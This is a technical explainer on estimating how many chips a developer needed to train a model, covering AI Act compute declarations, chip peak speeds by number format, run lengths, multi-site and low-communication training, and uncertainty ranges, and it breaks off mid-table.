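Developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU have to do a version of this calculation to find out whether they cross the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute, but developers may use any method that is accurate enough.

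The hardware-based method uses the conversion formula, solved for FLOP instead of chips. If a developer used several types of chip, the method uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changed during training, it calculates the FLOP for each period and adds the results. In one of the annex's examples, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which at 50% utilisation comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

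The architecture-based method counts operations. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the annex allows the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. This margin is comfortable for the architecture-based method. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a more detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%.

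With the hardware-based method, a wrong utilization figure can use up the whole margin. If Developer A's chips ran at 35% utilization but it used the 50% from the Commission's examples, its estimate would be too high by exactly 30% of the reported figure.

Even a declaration that met this standard would not show whether Developer A's declared chips were enough for the run. If the declared compute were 3×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be from 2.1×10^25 to 3.9×10^25. A 90-day run at 35% utilisation would then need 7,800 to 14,500 chips, and the declared 8,000 are just inside that range.

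The Commission also lets developers leave out recomputation done to save memory, failed experiments whose results they discard, and tests that do nothing to improve the model. These exclusions suit a law that uses compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, but they mean that a figure declared under the AI Act may be well below the total work of the developer's chips. An analyst who converts it into chip-hours will therefore get a minimum. Because the figure can omit recomputation, the analyst should convert it using model utilisation, as with an estimate made from the weights.

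### Checking a developer's declared figures

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask developers for both kinds of estimate and compare them. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, which they consider implausible, or conflict with other information from the developer, they would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs behind each estimate.

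A tenfold threshold is very loose. At 35% utilisation, 8,000 H100s could deliver about 2.2×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Developer A's model took 3×10^25, about 1.4 times as much, so it would pass easily. It arguably should, since the two kinds of estimate often differ by that much for innocent reasons. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. They also cite an earlier finding that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A real shortage of a few thousand chips would therefore be hard to tell apart from a poor guess at utilisation.

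The study acknowledges that comparing a developer's own estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting, because a developer can make its false figures agree. Open weights let outsiders verify only the number of active parameters, so the developer could still falsify the token count or the hardware figures. Overall, the study favours hardware-based estimates for regulation because they are simple and don't require developers to reveal their training methods. But regulators can't use these estimates to work out how many chips a developer has, since the number of chips is one of the inputs.

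Erben and colleagues also propose inferring chip-hours from the energy used in training. Developer A's 1.0 million chip-days would take about 17 gigawatt-hours at the H100's rated 700 watts, not counting cooling. The total would be the same for 8,000 chips running for 125 days and 11,100 running for 90, so the regulator could use it to check the chip-hours but not the number of chips. To check the number of chips, the regulator would need to know the power draw at a given time, which would be 5.6 megawatts in the first case and 7.8 in the second.

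If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has records of which chips it rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. They warn that this gives only an upper limit on the size of the training run, because the developer may have used the chips for other things. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies.

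Cloud companies may not need to assume the utilisation, however. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a monitoring service that tracked the pretraining of a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 chips for 711 hours. The service measures utilisation without needing the chips' number format, and its measurements were on average within one percentage point of the rate calculated from the training software's throughput. A regulator with access to such records could replace the least certain number in the hardware formula with a measured one. Outsiders checking Developer A don't have this access and must rely on what comparable developers have published.

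## Choosing the number format and the peak speed

Chip makers publish a separate peak speed for each number format, so a utilisation rate is meaningful only alongside the peak speed it refers to. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. If an analyst applied Developer A's 35% utilisation to the FP8 peak, they would calculate that a 90-day run needed 5,600 chips instead of 11,100, and the 8,000 declared chips would appear sufficient.

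### Why one chip has several peak speeds

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some of its bits hold the digits, and others hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number is. A format with fewer bits has less precision, less range or both. The H100 supports two versions of FP8, according to Nvidia (2022). One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and the other uses five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision.

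Shorter numbers use less memory and need smaller multiplying circuits, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The H100, for example, does its matrix arithmetic in 132 identical blocks. A presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024) lists 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per block per clock cycle in BF16 and 4,096 in FP8.

The doubling is a rule of thumb, and newer chips depart from it. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in FP8. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has a preliminary BF16 speed of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s and an FP8 speed of 17,500 trillion, more than four times as high. A developer training in FP8 on Rubin chips at 25% of the FP8 peak would be running at 109% of the BF16 peak.

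Peak speeds for 4-bit numbers are the least likely to suit a training estimate. Nvidia recommends its 4-bit format, NVFP4, for inference on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200 and B300. But Nvidia also publishes a 4-bit training speed for Rubin, so this may change.

### Peak speeds of the main chips

The table below gives each chip's dense peak speed, in trillions of FLOP/s. "Dense" means the chip does every multiplication, including those by zero. Nvidia states B200 and B300 speeds for a server of eight chips, and GB200 and GB300 speeds for a rack of 72, so the figures for these chips are Nvidia's divided by 8 or 72.

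| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version) | 989 | 1,979 | – | Maker |
| H200 (server version) | 989 | 1,979 | – | Maker |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | – | Analysts' conversion |
| H20 | about 148 | about 296 | – | Analysts' conversion |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | Maker |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | Maker |
| GB200, per Blackwell chip | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Maker |
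| GB300, per Blackwell chip | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Maker |
| Ascend 910C | about 700–860 | no native support | – | Analysts' conversion |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | about 1,000 | – | Analysts' conversion |

The H800 and H20 rows come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts an H800 as one H100 and an H20 as about 0.15 of one. The two Ascend rows come from analysts' ratios between Huawei and Nvidia chips, so they are much less certain than Nvidia's own figures.

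Peak speed also depends on the exact version of the chip. The H100 is sold as a plug-in card as well as in a server version, and Nvidia's datasheet rates the card at about 756 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. If Developer A had bought cards, a 90-day run at 35% utilisation would take 14,600 of them. Epoch AI advises assuming the server version for large training runs, which is reasonable, but a declaration that lists only "H100" doesn't specify the version. With "GB200", the number of chips is unclear because Nvidia uses the name for a module that contains two Blackwell chips, so 4,000 GB200s could mean 4,000 chips or 8,000.

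### Utilisation and peak speed must share a convention

The two utilisation rates for DeepSeek's V3 run, 33% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak, describe the same speed:

989×10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 1,979×10^12 × 0.165 ≈ 3.3×10^14 FLOP/s per chip

Combining 35% with the FP8 peak gives 6.9×10^14 FLOP/s, more than twice what DeepSeek achieved on a chip with the same peak speeds. For Developer A, that mistake makes a shortfall of 3,100 chips on a 90-day run look like a surplus of 2,400.

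It is safest to convert every published utilisation rate into useful FLOP/s per chip before comparing it with anything. Developer A's 35% of the BF16 peak is 3.5×10^14 FLOP/s, close to V3's figure. If a developer reports 35% without naming a format, the analyst can work out the speed for both formats and see which is plausible. On H100s, the higher speed, 6.9×10^14 FLOP/s, would need explaining.

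### Counting traps

Many specifications give peak speeds "with sparsity". If a developer has set enough of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications and run up to twice as fast. Epoch AI notes that this matters only for inference, so training estimates need the speed without sparsity. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, but both are half as high without sparsity, according to a footnote. So 1,979 trillion is both the chip's BF16 speed with sparsity and its FP8 speed without it. Applying 35% to the 3,958 trillion would cut Developer A's 90-day requirement to 2,800 chips, a quarter of the correct number.

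Even Nvidia's labels can be wrong. Nvidia's *DGX GB200* lists a 72-chip rack at 720 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity and 360 without. Nvidia's DGX GB300 page also lists 720, but labels it "without sparsity". That label is almost certainly a mistake, because the two racks should have the same FP8 speed. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that only 4-bit speed and memory improved, which matches Nvidia's technical description of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows FP8 speed rising from 4.5 quadrillion FLOP/s on the B200 to 10 quadrillion on the B300, apparently because its table compares a figure without sparsity to one with it.

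Software that counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation would report Developer A's run as 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and dividing by Nvidia's peak speed would again give 5,600 chips. The H100's design confirms that Nvidia counts two:

132 blocks × 2,048 steps × 2 operations × 1.83×10^9 cycles per second ≈ 989×10^12 FLOP/s

If each step counted as one operation, the chip would have to run at twice that clock speed to reach its published peak.

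Sparse speeds and single-counted operations both make a run look smaller than it was, so they can hide a real gap, while confusing integers with floating-point numbers can create a false gap. INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Its evenly spaced values work well enough for running a finished model but badly for training, where the numbers vary enormously in size. On the H100 and B200, the INT8 and FP8 speeds are the same, so confusing them doesn't change the result. On the B300, Nvidia gave up INT8 speed to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic, as Tom's Hardware explains, and INT8 is 24 times slower than FP8. An analyst who read the wrong row would rate a B300 at about a tenth of the speed of an H100, when its FP8 speed is more than twice the H100's.

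Using the speed of a chip's general-purpose circuits as its peak is a similar mistake. Nvidia's 2022 description of the H100 gives these circuits a preliminary BF16 speed of 120 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 1,000 trillion for its Tensor Cores, the circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI's older advice was to use the general-purpose speed in most cases, or else to lower the utilisation rate. That advice no longer makes sense for large language models. V3's chips averaged about 330 trillion FLOP/s, more than the general-purpose circuits could have reached. At 120 trillion, Developer A would appear to need 92,000 chips.

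### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100 in the same format. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI use 8-bit speeds, while Scher and colleagues use the H100's BF16 speed as their unit. The choice makes no difference for most Nvidia chips. A B200, for example, is worth 2.3 H100s in either format. But a Rubin chip is worth 4.0 in BF16 and 8.8 in FP8, so analysts will need to state the format for totals that include Rubin chips.

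H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. An H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower links to other chips. An H200 also counts as one H100, although Nvidia claims that its larger and faster memory makes it 1.9 times as fast as an H100 at running one version of Meta's Llama 2.

The H20 is the hardest chip to rate because its arithmetic is far slower than the H100's but its memory is very fast. Nvidia developed it for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. If Developer A's 8,000 chips were H20s, they would count as about 1,200 H100s, and the training run would take about 840 days at 35% utilisation, or more than nine months even at perfect utilisation. The low rating is therefore fair for training. But ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 for inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

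This matters for the comparison because a developer can divide its work between types of chip. Suppose that Developer A owned 10,000 H20s as well as its 8,000 H100s. The H20s would add only 1,500 H100-equivalents to its declared stock, but they could serve customers and leave every H100 free for training. An analyst who totals the chips in H100-equivalents and then subtracts an allowance for inference could wrongly find a gap. It is better to count each type of chip separately and convert only at the end.

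### Total Processing Performance

US export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's dense peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either 16-bit (989 × 16) or 8-bit (1,979 × 8) format. An H20 has a TPP of about 2,400.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the number format, so the score is the same in every format if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Otherwise, the rules use the highest score. A B300 scores 36,000 in BF16 or FP8 but 54,000 in its 4-bit format, so its TPP is 50% higher than a B200's, although it is no faster at BF16 or FP8 training.

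The BIS rule on rented computing power, for example, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, but the B300s could do only as much BF16 training as 500 H100s. The threshold is also equivalent to about 5,100 H20s, which match the 760 H100s in combined BF16 speed but would be far more useful for inference. An analyst who knows only a company's TPP total can't tell which of these stocks it has, and should find out the chip models before estimating what they could have trained.

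### Ascend chips and the leaked DeepSeek remarks

Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to convert because the evidence for their training speed is thin. One widely quoted conversion rate comes from a leaked transcript of a private question session that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in July 2026. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek's allocation was roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips.

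Some of the background is better supported. DeepSeek says it optimised V4 for Ascend, and Huawei says its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters reported that some of V4's training ran on Ascend chips, though Huawei's statement did not specify which stage. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a follow-on funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests the investor discussion was genuine. None of this confirms the number of chips or the exchange rate, and Cunningham cites no confirmation from DeepSeek or Huawei. An allocation may also be larger than the number of chips delivered.

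Cunningham, who analyses Chinese hardware, calculated his own ratios between Ascend and Blackwell chips:

| Comparison | Ascend chips per Blackwell | Blackwells equal to 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, 16-bit peak speed | 2.9–3.2 | 5,000–5,500 |
| 950DT, inference | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Liang's reported rate | 4 | 4,000 |
| 950 series, peak speed | 4.5–5.1 | 3,100–3,600 |
| 910C or 950DT, training | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

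Cunningham considers Liang's rate of four to one broadly consistent with the hardware, although it falls between the ratios for the two generations. Liang mentioned the 950 series, and if all 16,000 chips were of that type, four to one would slightly overrate Huawei's chips, though it would slightly underrate them for inference. Cunningham concludes that four to one is a sensible planning figure for inference but doesn't hold for training a frontier model.

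The number format explains part of the difference. DeepSeek trains in FP8, which the 950 series supports and the 910C does not. DeepSeek has run finished models on 910Cs by converting them to INT8, but a developer training on 910Cs would probably have to use 16-bit arithmetic. In BF16, an H100 is about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as a 910C. If the H100 can use FP8 and the 910C can't, the H100's advantage doubles. ChinaTalk's definition of an H100-equivalent allows INT8 speed in place of FP8, so a 910C's rating can include 8-bit arithmetic that is little use for training.

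The ratio of eight or ten to one for training is uncertain because it depends on how much of its peak speed the GB300 reaches. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run of 2.4×10^25 FLOP, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. Those times imply useful speeds of about 1.1×10^14 FLOP/s for the 950DT and 1.1×10^15 for the GB300, or about 44% of the GB300's BF16 peak. Beam's B300s averaged 18%. At 18%, the GB300 would be about four times as fast as the 950DT, which matches Liang's figure.

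Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.0×10^25 FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days. He infers from Meituan's remarks about memory that the chips were the older Ascend 910B or something similar. On those figures, each chip did about a fifth as much useful work per day as an H100 at 35% utilisation. But Meituan hasn't published the run's duration or utilisation, so the chip-day figure is Cunningham's modelled estimate.

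If Developer A's 8,000 declared chips were Ascend 950DTs, the shortfall would be much larger. Scaling up Cunningham's estimate gives about 34,000 of them for a 90-day run of 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the number of H100s the same run would need. His allowance for failures and low utilisation gives a range of 23,000 to 101,000, and even the low end is almost three times the declared stock.

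## Run length, cluster size and training across several sites

Developer A's 1.0 million chip-days could be 11,100 H100s running for 90 days or about 2,750 running for a year. The published weights don't show which, so an analyst can't call 8,000 chips too few without an upper limit on how long the run lasted. Records of past runs give a likely range for its length, and the economics of training gives a rough maximum.

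### How long developers train

Erben and colleagues gave their range of two to four months in 2025, and runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Another Epoch AI analysis, of data from 2018 on, found that training time grew 1.5-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold.

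If run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 over one year, two to four months would become roughly 85 to 170 days. Developer A would then need between 5,900 and 11,800 chips, a range that includes its declared 8,000. This is only a rough guide, because the trend covers the largest runs of their day. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, 17 times as much as Developer A's model. Smaller runs can be much shorter. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 57 days.

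### Why very long runs don't pay

A long run falls behind one that starts later with better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this into a simple model. A researcher has to finish by a deadline T and chooses a start date S. Starting early leaves more time, while starting late gives access to better technology. If the efficiency of chips and algorithms together grows at a rate g, then for a fixed budget:

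effective compute ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length depends only on how fast the technology improves. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1/g ≈ 0.71 years ≈ 8.6 months

Epoch AI estimates a ceiling on the length of a training run, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is a ceiling because a developer that also wants to release its model soon would choose a shorter run. On current trends, the largest runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

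The model is crude. Chips improve in jumps with each new generation, and a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run rather than rely only on the hardware it started with. Epoch AI acknowledges both points but doesn't think they change the conclusion much.

A developer that can't buy better chips next year because of export controls has less reason to wait. If only algorithms improve, g falls to 1.10 and the best run length rises to about 10.9 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a year as its practical limit, but notes that runs could last longer if developers expect progress or investment to slow.

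### A minimum chip count

Dividing the chip-days by the longest plausible run gives the fewest chips that could have trained the model. For Developer A, at 35% utilisation:

| Longest plausible run | Basis | Minimum H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 months | Epoch AI, low end | 5,400 |
| 8.6 months | Epoch AI, central estimate | 3,800 |
| 10.9 months | No improvement in available chips | 3,000 |
| 12 months | Epoch AI's practical limit | 2,750 |
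| 14.2 months | Epoch AI, high end | 2,300 |

The 8,000 declared chips exceed the minimum in every row, so run length alone can't show that Developer A used undeclared chips. Over 8.6 months, 8,000 H100s could deliver about 6.3×10^25 FLOP, twice the central estimate of the model's training compute. The minimum exceeds the declared stock only near the top of the token range, where 9×10^25 FLOP would require 11,500 chips. If Developer A had declared only 1,500 chips, the run would have taken 669 days, which would be hard to reconcile with any published account of how developers train.

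A training run also has a minimum length. Using more chips to finish sooner means processing more text in each batch, and beyond a certain batch size the extra text does little to improve each update. So an analyst shouldn't assume that a huge cluster could have finished the run in a few days.

### Memory and dates

The chips' memory must also hold the model during training. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists what must fit: the parameters, the optimiser's records and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The usual optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter. With the parameter and its gradient, that makes four numbers per parameter, or 16 bytes if each takes 32 bits.

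This calculation uses total parameters because the chips must also store the inactive experts. If Developer A's model had 1.6 trillion parameters, as V4-Pro does, it would need about 26 terabytes before activations, which is the memory of 320 H100s. Developers can reduce this by using shorter number formats or moving some of the data off the chips. Either way, holding the model in memory takes a few hundred chips, while finishing the run in time takes a few thousand, so memory rarely sets the minimum number of chips for a whole run.

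Dates often matter more. A run can't start before the chips arrive, and it has to end some time before the release. Suppose that Developer A published its model on 1 July and spent June on later training stages and testing. If all 8,000 chips were running by 1 January, they could have supplied 1.2 million chip-days by the end of May, which is plenty. If half of them arrived on 1 April, the total would be:

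4,000 × 151 days + 4,000 × 61 days = 848,000 chip-days

That is 15% too few, so Developer A would have needed 41% utilisation instead of 35% to make up the difference. A few published teams have reached 41%, so late delivery is a reason to question the run but is not conclusive. Delivery dates from customs records or company announcements can therefore make the comparison more precise than general evidence on run lengths can.

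### One run on several sites

A training run can span more than one data centre. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained on several clusters.

Google split the work on Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings with a method called data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch. The sites then exchange their gradients, which are the adjustments calculated from each part, and all apply the average. The resulting update is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. Nvidia tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

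Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts. A training run on this network would use 5×10^28 FLOP, over 1,600 times as much as Developer A's run. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. Sending the gradients round the network would take about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for light to travel through the fibre. Even if no chips computed during this exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

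Nobody has built this network, and a real one may perform worse. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) warns that fibre delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can prevent chips from computing and communicating at the same time, which lowers utilisation. The delay matters less when steps are longer, and Epoch AI's five-second steps are fairly long.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single site where they can get enough power. More sites mean more links that can fail, more complicated scheduling and more permits. Developer A's 8,000 chips would draw only 5.6 megawatts, so it would not need to split the run to get enough power. It might still split the run because it had bought or rented chips in different places.

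### Low-communication training

Data parallelism needs a fast link between sites because they exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over ordinary internet connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows:

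1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights, and every group continues from the result.

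For M groups, if θ is the starting weights and θₘ is the weights of group m after its H steps:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The second optimiser, OuterOpt, has momentum, meaning it carries over part of its previous updates. The inventors found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the weights.

The groups communicate once every H steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. However, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the groups train separately, the less the average of their updates resembles the update they would have made together. Epoch AI reports that the method's inventors used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

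According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends that trend to get a factor of 6 for 10,000 groups. The same trend gives about 1.15 for two groups. The extrapolated figures are rough because the trend is extended far beyond its data.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends the weights in fragments at different times while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at each exchange. Quantisation sends each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Epoch AI estimates that combining streaming and 4-bit numbers with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

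With sparsification, each group sends only its largest changes. To avoid losing the rest, it keeps a running record of the unsent changes and adds them to the next update, a technique called error feedback.

These methods still made every group wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, removes the wait. Groups keep training while a central synchroniser receives fragments of their weights, merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. The synchroniser gives more influence to groups that have processed more text since the last merge.

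The Google team tested this on small models and simulated the failures of a very large cluster. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. Average scores on text tests were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7. The advantage was smaller with fewer chips. At 150,000 chips the figures were 98% and 88%, and at Developer A's scale failures would be rare enough to make the difference very small.

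One training run used two kinds of Google's TPU chips. The slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest, but the run lost no time waiting for them, and the model scored about as well as one whose groups did wait. In another test, raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 for parts of the run cut the training time by 38% for the same total compute. An analyst therefore can't assume that a run used one type of chip or a constant number of them.

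The team's largest run took about 3×10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of Developer A's. The team found that quality held up better as models grew, but no published run has tested the method at 10^25 FLOP.

### The largest runs so far

The largest completed training run over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained the model for cryptocurrency rewards, and compares it with two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a more recent model that has more parameters but was trained on very little text. The compute figures below come from the usual formula.

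| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 82% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | not given | not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | about 160 B200s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6×10^20 | 48 A100s | 82% |

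Developer A's run would be more than 60 times as large as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans in April for a larger internet run than Covenant-72B, but no result seems to have appeared.

Covenant-72B had up to 20 groups at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A group trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. It sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position:

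(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each exchange was therefore 146 times smaller than a full one. Since the groups communicated only once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent full 32-bit gradients at every step.

Each group processed about 393,000 tokens per step, which comes to about 5.3×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 24% of a B200's BF16 peak. Including pauses, utilization was 22%, compared with an average of 18% for Beam's B300s.

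The loss in quality is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues admit the comparison isn't controlled, because the models learned from different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so better data since then could hide a sizeable loss from the training method.

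Some of the work was also wasted. On average, 24 groups submitted updates in each round, and the system used those of only 17. This waste came from letting strangers take part, so a company using its own chips would avoid it.

In Covenant-72B each group had to hold the entire model, so the memory of the smallest group limited the model's size. By the earlier calculation, a model as large as V4-Pro would need hundreds of H100s per group. Orion-100B avoided this limit by splitting the model into 16 parts, with one chip for each part and three copies of every part across five data centres. The chips had to exchange activations constantly, and the developers compressed these 64-fold. During its training phases the system ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one building. Cruz, whose organisation built the system, calls it a test of viability. The developers stopped the run after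 two days to save money, and it gives little evidence of how good a fully trained model would be.

### What distance adds to the chip count

To judge whether Developer A had enough chips for the training run, an analyst has to add up its chips at every site. The size of its largest data centre no longer limits the run, and several groups of 1,000 chips can count for nearly as much as one cluster of the same total size.

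They usually count for somewhat less, because the groups lose time to communication. If Developer A's run lost 15% of its chip time this way, its 8,000 chips would need 148 days instead of 125:

| Chip time lost between sites | Basis | H100s for a 90-day run | Days on 8,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One site | 11,100 | 125 |
| 5.5% | Covenant-72B, pauses | 11,800 | 133 |
| 15% | Assumption for Developer A | 13,100 | 148 |
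| 18% | INTELLECT-1, pauses | 13,600 | 153 |
| 35% | Orion-100B, training phases | 17,100 | 193 |

Training across several sites loses some computing time, which raises the number of chips required. An analyst who ignores this will underestimate a shortfall in the declared chips. The correction applies only if the utilisation rate comes from a single-site run, because a rate measured across several sites already includes the lost time.

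When low-communication training makes a model worse, the developer can compensate by training on more tokens. If the analyst has the true token count, the FLOP estimate already includes this extra work, and multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 would count it twice. An estimate based on benchmark scores does need the correction, because it gives the compute a conventional run would have needed to reach the same scores.

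Low-communication training also lets a developer publish a model trained mostly on other people's chips. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, so its training compute would exceed what its developer's own chips could supply, even if the developer had declared them all. Outside chips would be a much less likely explanation for such a gap in a model of Developer A's size. At 35% utilisation, 8,000 H100s deliver about 2.8×10^18 FLOP/s. Folding@home, which Epoch AI describes as the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s, and it was simulating proteins rather than training a model. Epoch AI finds that internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but doesn't expect them to catch up with the largest conventional runs this decade.

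## Turning uncertain inputs into a range of chip counts

At 35% utilisation, a 90-day run of 3×10^25 FLOP needs 11,100 H100s, which is 3,100 more than Developer A declared. That shortfall assumes a single value for each input. The same calculation gives about 3,700 chips if Developer A trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, and 33,000 if it trained on 150 trillion.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of three ranges: training compute of 1×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP (based on a vague token count), utilisation of 25% to 45%, and a run of 60 to 150 days. Combining the extremes gives 1,700 to 70,000 H100s, which is too wide to be useful and overstates the uncertainty. If the three inputs are unrelated, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all of them fall beyond the ends that raise the chip count, and the same chance that all of them fall beyond the ends that lower it.

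### Errors that multiply

The chip count comes from multiplying and dividing, so an error in any input multiplies the result. On an ordinary scale such errors look lopsided. The top of Developer A's compute range is 6×10^25 FLOP above the central estimate and the bottom is only 2×10^25 below it, yet both are wrong by a factor of three. Logarithms make the two errors the same size, and they turn the calculation into a sum:

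log(chips) = log(FLOP) − log(peak speed) − log(utilisation) − log(time)

When independent errors add, the square of the total error is the sum of their squares. The total is smaller than the sum of the separate errors because errors in different inputs sometimes cancel.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The quantity is as likely to be more than double its central value as less than half of it. It can't be negative, and its distribution has a long tail of high values. A central value and a factor to multiply or divide it by describe the distribution completely. For a 90% range, the central value is the square root of low × high, and the factor is the square root of high ÷ low.

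### Developer A's range

For Developer A, those rules give:

| Input | 90% range | Central value | Factor either way | Log₁₀ of factor | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 | 3.00 | 0.477 | 0.228 | 80% |
| Run length | 60 to 150 days | 95 days | 1.58 | 0.199 | 0.040 | 14% |
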